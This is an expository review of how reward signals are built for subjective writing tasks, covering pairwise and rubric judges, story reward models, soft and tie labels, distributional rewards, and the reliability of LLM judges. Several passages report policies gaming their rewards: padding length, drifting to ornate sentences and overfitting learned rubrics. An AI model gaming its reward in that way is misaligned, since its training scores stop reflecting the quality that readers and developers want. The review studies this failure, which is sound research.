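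The list changes as the policy improves. A new response that falls beyond either end can extend the list. When many responses fall between two markers, the middle one becomes a new marker. A marker is removed if no response lands near it for three passes through the data. By the end of training, the lists held about 7.5 responses on average, and most of those near the top came from the policy.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B as the policy and 1,000 prompts. The table shows the average over four benchmarks and the score on WritingBench alone, which is given here on a 100-point scale.

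| How the policy got its reward | Four benchmarks | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.0 | 62.5 |
| Separate scores | 53.1 | 65.4 |
| Comparison with seven fixed responses | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| Comparison of every pair in the group | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 67.3 |

Comparing responses with fixed ones did slightly worse than not comparing them, which supports Jia and colleagues' worry that the policy will improve beyond its references. RankBuffer did almost as well as comparing every pair, while the judge read and wrote less than half as much text. That was still three and a half times as much text as scoring each response separately, because the judge has to reread the stored responses each time.

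The gain over separate scores is much smaller for writing than for general requests. Most of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 73% to 83%. Small differences between variants are hard to trust. Freezing the lists early lowered results by 2.3 points when the lists began with responses from a public dataset, but raised them by 1.2 points when the lists began with the policy's own responses.

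A larger problem is that the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged the responses during training and on all four benchmarks. If the policy had learned some habit that this model scores highly but readers dislike, its scores would still have gone up, and no human readers checked whether this had happened.

### Reward models trained on stories

Better ways of using a judge's verdicts don't help if the verdicts are poor. Fein and colleagues trained a judge on Reddit upvotes, but it did much worse with new readers and machine-written stories. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a broader mix of training data. They built a test called StoryRMB and a reward model called StoryReward, which learns from pairs of stories but scores each story separately.

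StoryRMB has 1,133 prompts with four stories each, and the judge must find the preferred one, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, at 66.3%, while several published reward models did worse than guessing, one of them at 14.9%. Existing judges did particularly badly when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by models. Of the two similarly sized versions of StoryReward, the one built on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0% and the one built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 61.4%, less than GPT-4o. The test partly measures agreement with other models, because four language models made the initial ranking of the machine-written stories, and people checked the result or took over when the models strongly disagreed.

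The roughly 100,000 training pairs came from four sources:

- About 6,000 pairs of human stories of a similar kind, in which the more widely read one counts as better.
- About 30,000 human stories, each paired with a copy that a model had damaged in a limited way, for example by rewriting the ending.
- About 10,000 pairs of machine-written continuations, in which one model had seen how the author really continued the story and the other had not.
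- Pairs of machine-written stories labelled by another model, which make up the remainder and so more than half of the total.

When Xia and colleagues simply paired human stories with machine-written ones, the reward model quickly learned to tell them apart by surface differences and then performed poorly. The indirect methods are meant to avoid this problem. Limited rewrites make the shortcut harder to learn, but the damaged copies all contain machine-written text, so a reward model could still learn to dislike machine phrasing instead of bad endings. Xia and colleagues also used only 20 examples to check the assumption that people's stories are better.

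StoryReward was tested against human readers. A model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and two annotators independently ranked every set, with a senior annotator settling disagreements. The story picked by the Qwen-based version of StoryReward ranked above the one picked by each of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases and below it in 14% to 26%. This is good evidence that StoryReward can choose among finished stories. Using it for training is riskier because a policy can adapt to its preferences, whereas the stories in this test were already written.

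### Rewarding what the prompt asks for

Another way to get reliable pairs is to base them on something less subjective. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a request with several requirements, then answer it again with some of the requirements deleted. Suppose the request is for a eulogy of under 200 words that mentions a garden and ends with a question. A response written without the last two instructions will probably have no garden and no question, so the response to the full request counts as better without anyone having to read either.

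A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on such pairs was tested on sets of five responses to the same prompt, each missing one more requirement than the last. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.946 with the intended order, compared with 0.957 for human annotators. The annotators were told to rank by how many requirements a response met, not by general impressions of quality. The reward model is therefore nearly as good as people at noticing missing requirements, but the test barely measures whether it can judge which of two complete eulogies is more moving.

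Policies trained with this judge improved on WritingBench. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.0 to 64.4 overall and from 53.0 to 59.0 on literature and art, while training with the untrained 7B model as judge brought the overall score to 62.1. Jia and colleagues' gibberish-prone policy also scored highly on WritingBench, which makes these gains weaker evidence of better writing. On Arena-Write, the win rate rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. Ren and colleagues describe this benchmark as based on human preferences, but the evaluation prompt they print is written for an automated judge.

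There is some evidence that rewarding a model only for meeting explicit requirements makes its writing worse. In *RLMR* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter policy trained this way raised its instruction-following score from 74.8% to 83.9%, but its writing-quality score fell from 6.14 to 5.73. Training only on a reward for writing quality left the policy weak at following instructions, and combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

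Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use a similar mixture without any comparisons. Before training, they give each prompt a rubric and small programs that check properties such as length. The reward is a weighted average of the rubric score, the share of programs that the response passes and a judge's overall mark out of ten, which counts for less as training goes on. On Creative Writing v3, an automatically scored benchmark, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.4 to 79.8, and three other policies gained between 2.9 and 7.1 points. Scoring responses separately can therefore improve creative writing, at least when an automated judge measures it and the model starts out weak. Because the method combines several scores, it may produce fewer ties than a single mark would.

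### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes a reward for subjective prompts in which the model judges its own work. K2 writes several responses, then acts as critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against written criteria. Some criteria, such as clarity and fluent conversation, apply to every request, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. A third set is meant to block known exploits. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer, a habit that Jia and colleagues measured.

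Moonshot keeps updating the critic while the policy trains, using responses to prompts with checkable answers, and argues that this also grounds the critic's more subjective judgments. Training on these tasks can correct the critic when it prefers a wrong sum or a broken program, but not when it prefers the worse of two poems. Some of the skill may carry over, for instance to spotting a false claim in an essay, but how much carries over to taste is doubtful. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3, a later model in the same family, was far better at picking correct answers than at matching people's preferences.

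Moonshot also acknowledges that, because the criteria discourage hedging, the critic may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The policy can then exploit this preference, which comes from a rule meant to prevent a different exploit.

Newer open-weight models appear to use the same general kinds of reward. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training relies on rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks, but this does not establish what either company rewards in a poem.

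### When judges rank models above expert writers

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the more basic problem that judges may prefer the very style that training is supposed to improve. The Meta-led paper is mainly about AI agents that do research, but one part concerns how models write. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a well-written academic paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. Both models then judged the replacements against the originals.

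When asked only which version was better, the judges chose the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had written for each section, the model's version won every time. Those rubrics mostly listed claims and results from the paper that the section should mention, so a model that crammed in the whole paper scored higher than an author who had left things out on purpose.

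Li and colleagues always count the published section as better, though a judge might sometimes be right to disagree. But the pattern fits other evidence. StoryRMB found a similar bias towards machine-written stories, and in *JudgeBreak* reward models consistently gave higher scores to the creative texts that experts rated lower.

They address this by learning how to write rubrics, starting with a general instruction for producing one from the rest of the paper. A judge uses the rubric to score the original section and a model's version, and another model reads the failures and revises the instruction so that the original does better. This second model must look for real differences in quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship, and a length limit stops it from piling up criteria. On held-out papers, the average score of the originals rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average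 for the model's versions fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The learned rubrics give credit for economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

The judge here scores each of the policy's responses alone, unlike the judge in Writing-Zero. The comparison between experts and models happens earlier, when the criteria are developed.

The learned rubrics could reward any trait that distinguishes human writing from machine writing, good or bad. One check suggests that they also measure quality. Well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by only 0.37. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, the three margins would have been about equal.

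The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with the learned rubrics as its reward. They repeated the process for two other tasks, continuing a literary story in the author's style and writing a section of a Wikipedia article. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge during training, scored the results on a scale where the human text gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
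|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

Only this policy had trained on rubrics like those used for scoring, which makes its lead over larger models on papers and stories less impressive. Li and colleagues attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the training judge, which was not good enough to detect the flaws. A judge needs some ability of its own to apply good criteria. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B as a judge preferred machine-written stories and articles to human ones.

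In blind comparisons, human readers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of papers and by 19 to 1 on stories, margins that are very unlikely to be due to chance. This gives the method some support, but the readers were the researchers themselves, who knew what it was meant to improve, and the sections they read were about their own papers. They also did not compare the policy with the larger models or with one trained on ordinary rubrics.

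### How policies exploited the learned rubrics

*Aligning Autoresearch* also describes in unusual detail how a policy exploits learned preferences. The first problem was that, without a target length, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored better for it. Li and colleagues therefore set a target length for every task. The models mostly complied, but used much of their reasoning to count words.

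The policy also overfit the rubrics. After one round of training on sections of papers, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human authors' score. The researchers then learned a second set of rubrics aimed at its remaining faults, on which it scored 7.0 and the untrained model scored 10.4. Part of that gap is expected, because the second set was designed to find this policy's faults, but it also means that the first round had introduced faults the original model lacked. After training on both sets, the policy scored 10.4 on the second. On a third set, kept only for testing, it scored 9.6, compared with 8.4 before any training. Because of this overfitting, the table reports the lowest of the three scores.

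New rubrics help only with faults that a judge can detect. In the stories, the policy drifted towards long, ornate sentences without any penalty from the judge. Li and colleagues measured this drift with a short program, then tried multiplying the rubric reward by a second reward for matching the author's surface style.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Before training | Rubrics only | Rubrics and program |
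|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on rubrics alone doubled the average sentence length and increased the number of semicolons almost tenfold. The correction program brought both most of the way back to the levels in the original stories, though the generated stories still had less than a third as many questions and exclamations. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the correction, so it did not reflect a change that many readers would notice within a paragraph.

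## Labels that record disagreement

Rubrics, rankings and trained judges all end in one verdict per pair, even when readers are divided over it. A developer can instead store the votes as a soft label, which is 0.6 if six of ten readers choose the river metaphor and four choose the weaver. (A single judge's probability has the same form, but it measures that judge's uncertainty, which need not match the division among readers.)

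For a soft label p, the training loss is

loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

where d is the river's reward minus the weaver's. The first term pushes the gap up and the second pushes it down. The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − p, so the two balance when sigmoid(d) = p, which gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

For a 60–40 split, the target gap between the two scores is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the gap grows beyond this, training narrows it. A hard label sets the probability of preferring the majority's choice to 1, so training keeps widening the gap, although at a gap of 3 the push has fallen to a tenth of its initial strength.

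An 8–2 vote corresponds to a gap of 1.39 and a 9–1 vote to 2.20, but a unanimous vote again puts no limit on the gap, even if only three people voted. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) therefore uses the number of votes on each side to estimate the underlying probability, and trains on that estimate. One simple estimate adds an imaginary vote to each side. A 3–0 vote then gives a probability of 4/5 and a gap of 1.39, and a 30–0 vote gives 31/32 and 3.43.

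A developer can get the same average loss without storing fractions by training on six copies of the pair labelled "river" and four labelled "weaver". So when Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with each annotator's verdict as a separate example, they were testing soft labels, except for ties. The models became less decisive about every kind of pair, but no better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from the rest. On MultiPref, the average probability the models gave their preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where annotators agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where annotators agreed on a tie.

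*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead gives divided pairs less weight. It multiplies the gap inside the DPO loss by 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 0 for an even one. At the start of training, the 60–40 pair therefore has a fifth of the effect of a hard label. An ordinary soft label has the same initial effect but stops widening the gap at a target, while the geometric version continues to widen it. The method produced better policies than either hard labels or ordinary soft labels when most labels were only moderately confident. The labels came from a model, PaLM 2-L, so the experiments provide little evidence about divided human taste. An evenly divided pair also has no effect on training, which amounts to discarding it.

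### Ties as labels

Annotators can also decline to choose between two responses. Developers often discard these pairs, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the makers of Llama 3 as an example. A simple alternative is to treat a tie as a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) credits Nakano and colleagues with an early use of this method.

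Ignoring ties can distort the measured strength of a preference, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) points out. Suppose 30 of 100 readers choose the river, 20 choose the weaver and 50 call a tie. The reward gap depends on what the developer does with those 50:

| Treatment of ties | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.41 |
| Count each as half a vote for either side | 0.20 |
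| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | 0.27 |
| Fit the Davidson model | 0.41 |

The last two are older statistical models that Chen and colleagues built into DPO. In the Rao-Kupper model, a reader calls a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold α. The river wins with probability sigmoid(d − α), the weaver wins with probability sigmoid(−d − α), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In the Davidson model, a tie is more likely the more evenly matched the responses are, but the ratio of wins depends only on the reward gap, so a ratio of 30 to 20 gives a gap of 0.41 however many readers abstain.

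Chen and colleagues tested both on translation and summarisation. For each sentence to translate, they sampled 32 translations and treated the two with the closest quality scores as a tie. Adding such pairs to ordinary DPO, which still had to treat one as the winner, made the policy worse. With the new models, the ties did not make the policy worse, and they kept it closer to its starting point. These were ties in measured quality, though, so the experiment does not show how the method handles differences of taste.

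*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to graded labels, with zero for a tie and larger numbers for stronger preferences. The reward model then has to learn which option is preferred and by how much. A label of zero can still mean either that people have no preference or that their preferences are split.

### A mean and a variance for each response

To separate those cases, Zhang and colleagues built distributional reward models, which give each response a mean μ and a variance σ². The mean represents how much readers like the response on average, and the variance how much they differ. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve with

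mean = μ_A − μ_B  
variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for readers who tend to rate the two responses alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The area under the curve in each band is the predicted share of annotators who will give that label. Training brings these predictions as close as possible to the labels that the annotators actually gave.

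The 25 readers gave both metaphors an average rating of 3.6, but the standard deviation was 0.49 for the river and 1.2 for the weaver. With ρ at zero, these figures predict 30% ties, 23% slight preferences for each metaphor and 12% significant preferences for each. If both standard deviations were 0.3, the same averages would predict 76% ties.

Zhang and colleagues look for divided pairs by taking the distance between the two means and subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result suggests division. They again measure success with AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

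| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted spread of 1-to-5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new method improved AUROC by 0.16 without losing accuracy at picking the preferred response. The earlier method ignored ties and the strength of preferences, which may be why it did worse on both measures.

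An AUROC of 0.615 is still only modestly better than guessing. One possible weakness is that ρ depends on the share of annotators who called a tie, so it can never be negative. Among the 25 readers, the ten who gave the weaver full marks also gave the river its lowest ratings. When tastes are opposed like this, the true difference between rewards varies more than the model can represent. The model also assumes a bell curve, which cannot represent the two peaks that a divided readership may produce.

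Zhang and colleagues also used the model that predicts ratings to look for divisive prompts in WildBench. They read the 50 prompts with the highest scores and found 21 on which responses differed over whether to comply, and 8 that were underspecified. In the first group, the benchmark's automated judge always preferred the response that complied. They recommend removing such prompts from benchmarks, where a model could otherwise lose marks for a reasonable refusal. But removing them from training would leave the policy with no practice at handling them.

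### Scores that depend on the reader

A variance shows that readers differ but not which reader wants what. For that, the reward needs another input, u, which can stand for a person, a group or a requested style:

P(reader u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A, u) − r(B, u))

Suppose 60% of readers have a gap of 2 in favour of the river and 40% have a gap of 2 in favour of the weaver. Each reader will choose their favourite 88% of the time, and together they will choose the river about 58% of the time. A single shared score reproduces that 58% with a gap of only 0.31, which is much weaker than any reader's preference.

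Individual tastes have to be reasonably stable for this to work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology each compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories. The students agreed with one another on the better story only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. For six of the seven, though, at least one quality, such as engagement or authenticity, matched their own overall choices fairly well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. They seem to have applied different standards consistently. But the students rated the qualities and the whole story together, so liking a story may have influenced every answer, and seven people are too few to identify types of reader.

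Scores for a group need less data about each person than scores for an individual. Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers might need separate scores, because each group's combined ratings were reliable but the two sets were very different. Real data on individuals is scarce, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements.

The easiest version is a style that the user states in the prompt. In May 2026, Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on this in *RMGAP*. They took prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had models write four responses to each that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. When the original prompt asked what "armed robbery" means, one new prompt requested a precise legal definition and another requested an explanation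 for teenagers at a community safety workshop. With two paraphrases of each new prompt, there were 13,164 prompts for 1,097 sets of responses.

Each response is the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A reward model that ranked the four responses the same way for every prompt would get exactly 50% of paired comparisons right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The best results were 70.0% on paired comparisons and 49.3% on picking the best of four. A model would score 70% on paired comparisons if it followed the requested style in 40% of them and used its own fixed ranking in the rest.

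Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best paired accuracy on writing, scoring 67.7% in pairs and 45.2% in sets of four. A 7-billion-parameter model that rated each response separately scored 33.0% in pairs. Paired scores below 50% probably reflect ties, since Zhou and Li count equal ratings as mistakes.

Paraphrasing the prompt also changed many rankings. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that wrote out the whole ranking at once, did so in only 16%, although it was about as accurate as Skywork. The test is strict, because even swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure.

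RMGAP probably makes the task easier than it would be with real users, who often don't say which style they want. Models wrote all the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the sets. Zhou and Li did not train a policy, so a higher score may not lead to better writing.

### Can a panel of models replace the votes?

Soft labels need several opinions on every pair, which is expensive if they come from people. Models are cheaper, so a developer might poll nine of them and record how their votes split. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared such a panel with people. The nine models came from seven families, and the main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item also had labels from 100 people.

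The models tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. The same calculation for ten human labels gives 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference to the judges' figure, and having the models reason first lowered it to 1.9.

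Kohli also measured the gap between the panel's split and the human split as the share of votes that would have to change for the two to match. The gap was 19% on the third of items where people agreed most and 35% on the third where they disagreed most. Some of this comes from the size of the panel, because nine people drawn at random would miss an even two-way split by about 14% on average and an even three-way split by about 18%. The models missed by roughly twice as much on the most divided items.

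The story study suggests that the problem extends to creative work. It compared stories by models trained to reason with stories by similar models without that training. The students chose the reasoning model's story in 55% of votes, and a combination of automated judges chose it in 59 of 60 pairs. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because a judge that always followed a 55% majority would choose the same side every time. But for the two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model got only 43% of the students' votes, and the judges still chose it in 19 of 20 pairs. Individual students chose reasoning models between 37% and 80% of the time, while all five versions of the automated judge heavily favoured them.

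A panel of LLM judges can disagree as much as people do, but about different things. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with people's on answers in Indian languages. For naturalness of language, the correlation was 0.36 both between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. For whether an answer met checkable requirements, the correlation between a judge and a person rose to 0.42, not far below the 0.47 between two people.

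On health questions, the typical judge's scores also varied less than half as much as people's. Fine-tuning three open models on human labels raised the variation in their scores to the human level but barely improved their agreement with people's scores. Averaging several judges' scores did not help either, because the average moved towards what the judges had in common. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, a vote among eight untrained judges likewise predicted human preferences less well than one small judge trained on those preferences.

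Panels are better at showing where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human coders. Kohli found the same tendency, but the correlation between the panel's disagreement and people's was only 0.30. A developer could send human readers the pairs that divide a panel, but would miss many of the pairs that divide people.

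Another option is to ask one model to predict how annotators will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. Asking what proportion of people would choose a label worked better than asking for the likeliest label ten times and counting the answers. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than their ordinary counterparts on divided items. In 40 examples that Ni and colleagues read from the hate speech and emotion tasks, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

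On divided HelpSteer2 pairs, the best language model's predictions were off by 18 percentage points on average. A small model fine-tuned on human labels was off by only 9, but answering "50%" every time would never be off by more than 10, because these pairs had at most five annotators and at least two on the losing side. On a random sample of pairs, the small model could not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones, and the best language model did so only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23.

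### A recorded split can still lead to one style

Even perfect soft labels do not guarantee varied writing. With a reward gap of 0.41, the river has the higher average reward, so a policy that only maximises reward will write about rivers every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this. Chen and colleagues give the ratio that an ideal DPO policy would reach:

(river / weaver) after training = (river / weaver) before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

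The table applies this to a model that starts out writing both metaphors equally often. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

| Readers who prefer the river | River's share with β = 1 | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, a value that Chen and colleagues used for summaries, a 60–40 split among readers becomes a 98–2 split in the policy's outputs. The formula describes the ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. When readers are evenly split, the policy keeps its starting proportions, so a model that already writes mostly about rivers will continue to do so.

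Setting β to 1 would make the policy reproduce the readers' proportions, including their mistakes. If one annotator in ten overlooked a false statement, the policy would write the false version 10% of the time. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* reports a related problem in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where the training data clustered around one poor action and one good one. Training on ordinary soft labels reproduced the data so closely that the policy's most likely action was in the poor cluster. That is a failure if one cluster is worse, but if the two clusters were rivers and weavers, a developer might want to keep both.

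A distributional reward model gives the developer more control but doesn't solve this. The developer can subtract some of the standard deviation from the mean, which favours the river metaphor because nobody dislikes it much, or add it, which favours the weaver metaphor because some readers love it. Either rule still favours one metaphor for everyone. A reward that depends on the reader allows both, provided the policy knows who is asking. If someone types only "Write a metaphor about time", the policy has no information about the reader and will probably produce the river metaphor.

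## How a prompt is found too hard to judge

A developer who does not want to store divided votes can drop the pairs that a judge seems unable to decide. The table lists five tests for finding these pairs. Each test can also flag a pair for a reason that has little to do with the prompt.

| Test | The developer drops a pair if | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | the verdict changes when the responses trade places | The judge favours one position |
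| Repeated runs | the same judge picks a different winner when asked again | Random sampling of the judge's words |
| Panel split | several judges pick different winners | One of the judges is weak |
| Score margin | a reward model scores the two responses almost equally | The model never learned the quality that separates them |
| Stated confidence | the judge says it is unsure | The judge is bad at estimating its own reliability |

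All five tests apply to a pair of responses, so the developer needs another rule for deciding whether to keep the prompt. For the same prompt, two river metaphors might fail every test, while a river metaphor and a line of gibberish would pass them all. A strict rule removes the prompt after one failed pair, and a lenient rule keeps it if any pair passes.

Two of the tests have done poorly at detecting when people's tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues found that small score margins did not identify the pairs annotators disagreed on, and in Kohli's study a panel's disagreement only loosely matched disagreement among people.

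### Choosing a threshold with human labels

A confidence test needs a cut-off. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set it by checking the judge against people. The judge gives each pair a verdict and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The verdict counts only if c is at least λ, and otherwise the judge abstains. The aim is to find a λ for which

P(verdict matches the human label, given c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

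where α is the rate of disagreement that the developer will accept.

The search uses about 500 pairs with human labels. It starts with λ close to 1, where few pairs pass, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that pass. It uses that count to calculate the highest plausible true rate of disagreement. It then lowers λ step by step, repeating the calculation each time, and keeps the last value before this upper limit exceeds α.

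Suppose α is 10%. If 100 pairs pass and the judge disagrees with people on 5 of them, the true rate could be as high as 9.1%, which is acceptable. If 200 pairs pass at a lower threshold and the judge disagrees on 16, the observed rate is only 8%, but the true rate could be 11%, so this threshold is too low. (Both limits allow a 10% chance of error.)

The method works with most measures of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judge abstain more often. The judge's stated confidence is a poor measure. On one set of chat comparisons, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability it assigned to its answer did better, at 0.64. Both measures were off by about 22 percentage points on average, and usually too high.

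Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with a few example labels from a different annotator, and average the results. This raised the AUROC to 0.72 and cut the average error to about 10 points. They describe the method as simulating annotators, but example labels assigned at random did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error of 11 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from prompting several times with different examples.

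When a judge abstains, the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own confidence threshold. Jung and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on 78% of all pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together reached the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but left 37% of the pairs without a verdict. Simply accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.85 kept 95% of the pairs but almost never reached the target.

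Passing a pair to a stronger judge directly tests whether the first judge was the problem. Jung and colleagues compared human votes on the pairs that no judge would decide with votes on the pairs that the judges did decide, using three to five people per pair. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority on the undecided pairs, against 90.2% on the decided ones. Random voting would give between 69% and 75% with so few people. The abstentions therefore follow human disagreement to some extent, but many of the undecided pairs must have had a clear favourite.

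The guarantee also applies only to the average across all pairs, so the labels for one kind of task could be much worse than the target. If there were equally many coding and poetry pairs, a judge that matches people on 95% of the coding pairs and 75% of the poetry pairs would meet a target of 85%.

### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI judges to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that went against a judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The rate exceeded 20% on 8 pairs for each judge. It reached 56% on one reasoning question, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

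The pairs were close by design. When the judges scored the responses separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet they often named a winner when they had to compare the two. A single verdict doesn't show how close the responses are. It matched the majority of the 50 runs 87% of the time on average. Reaching 95% agreement with that majority took 11 runs, and for the 15 least stable pairs, reaching even 90% took 15.

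Instability depended more on the type of task than on which of the two judges was used, which suggests that repeated runs measure something about the prompt. The results do not support the idea that unstable verdicts indicate subjectivity, since coding was among the least stable categories and roleplay among the most stable. Verdicts on the ethics questions never flipped for one judge and had a flip rate of 27% for the other. Each category had only two to four questions, so these figures are anecdotal.

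The judge's instructions and temperature also affect the result. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning gave a different majority winner in 5 of 20 cases. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time, cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. A developer could make most unstable pairs look stable this way, although the responses would be as close in quality as before.

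Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how OpenAI's systems run the model. Position bias could also have caused them, because the order of the responses varied randomly between runs. One judge in the study favoured the first response on 72% of pairs, but this figure is hard to interpret because the judge may have been favouring its own model's responses.

### Swapping the order

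Position bias is easier to isolate when the judge sees each pair once in each order. Suppose a judge has a real preference and picks its favourite with probability p, whatever the order. Its verdict reverses if it picks the favourite in one order but not in the other, which has a probability of

2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 50%, the rate for a judge with no preference at all. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability q. Its verdict reverses whenever it picks the same position twice, which has a probability of

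q² + (1 − q)²

This is never less than 50%. A reversal rate above 50% therefore points to position bias, because random wavering alone cannot produce it.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) make this argument and apply it to judges from four families of open models. The judges compared the same responses to 194 open-ended prompts, and 55.4% of all verdicts reversed when the responses swapped order. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. If Gemma chose by position alone, it would have to pick the first response about 88% of the time to produce its rate. For Qwen and Llama, the rate does not show whether the cause was position bias or random variation.

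A developer who filtered the same pairs with Qwen would keep 58% of them, and one who used Gemma would keep 21%. Qwen could judge most of the pairs that Gemma failed.

The layout of the judge's prompt also affects its verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, November 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with each summary cut to about a tenth of the article's length. Depending on the judge and the layout, 24% to 53% of verdicts reversed. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed its verdict on 53% of pairs when the article came before the summaries and on 33% when it came after them.

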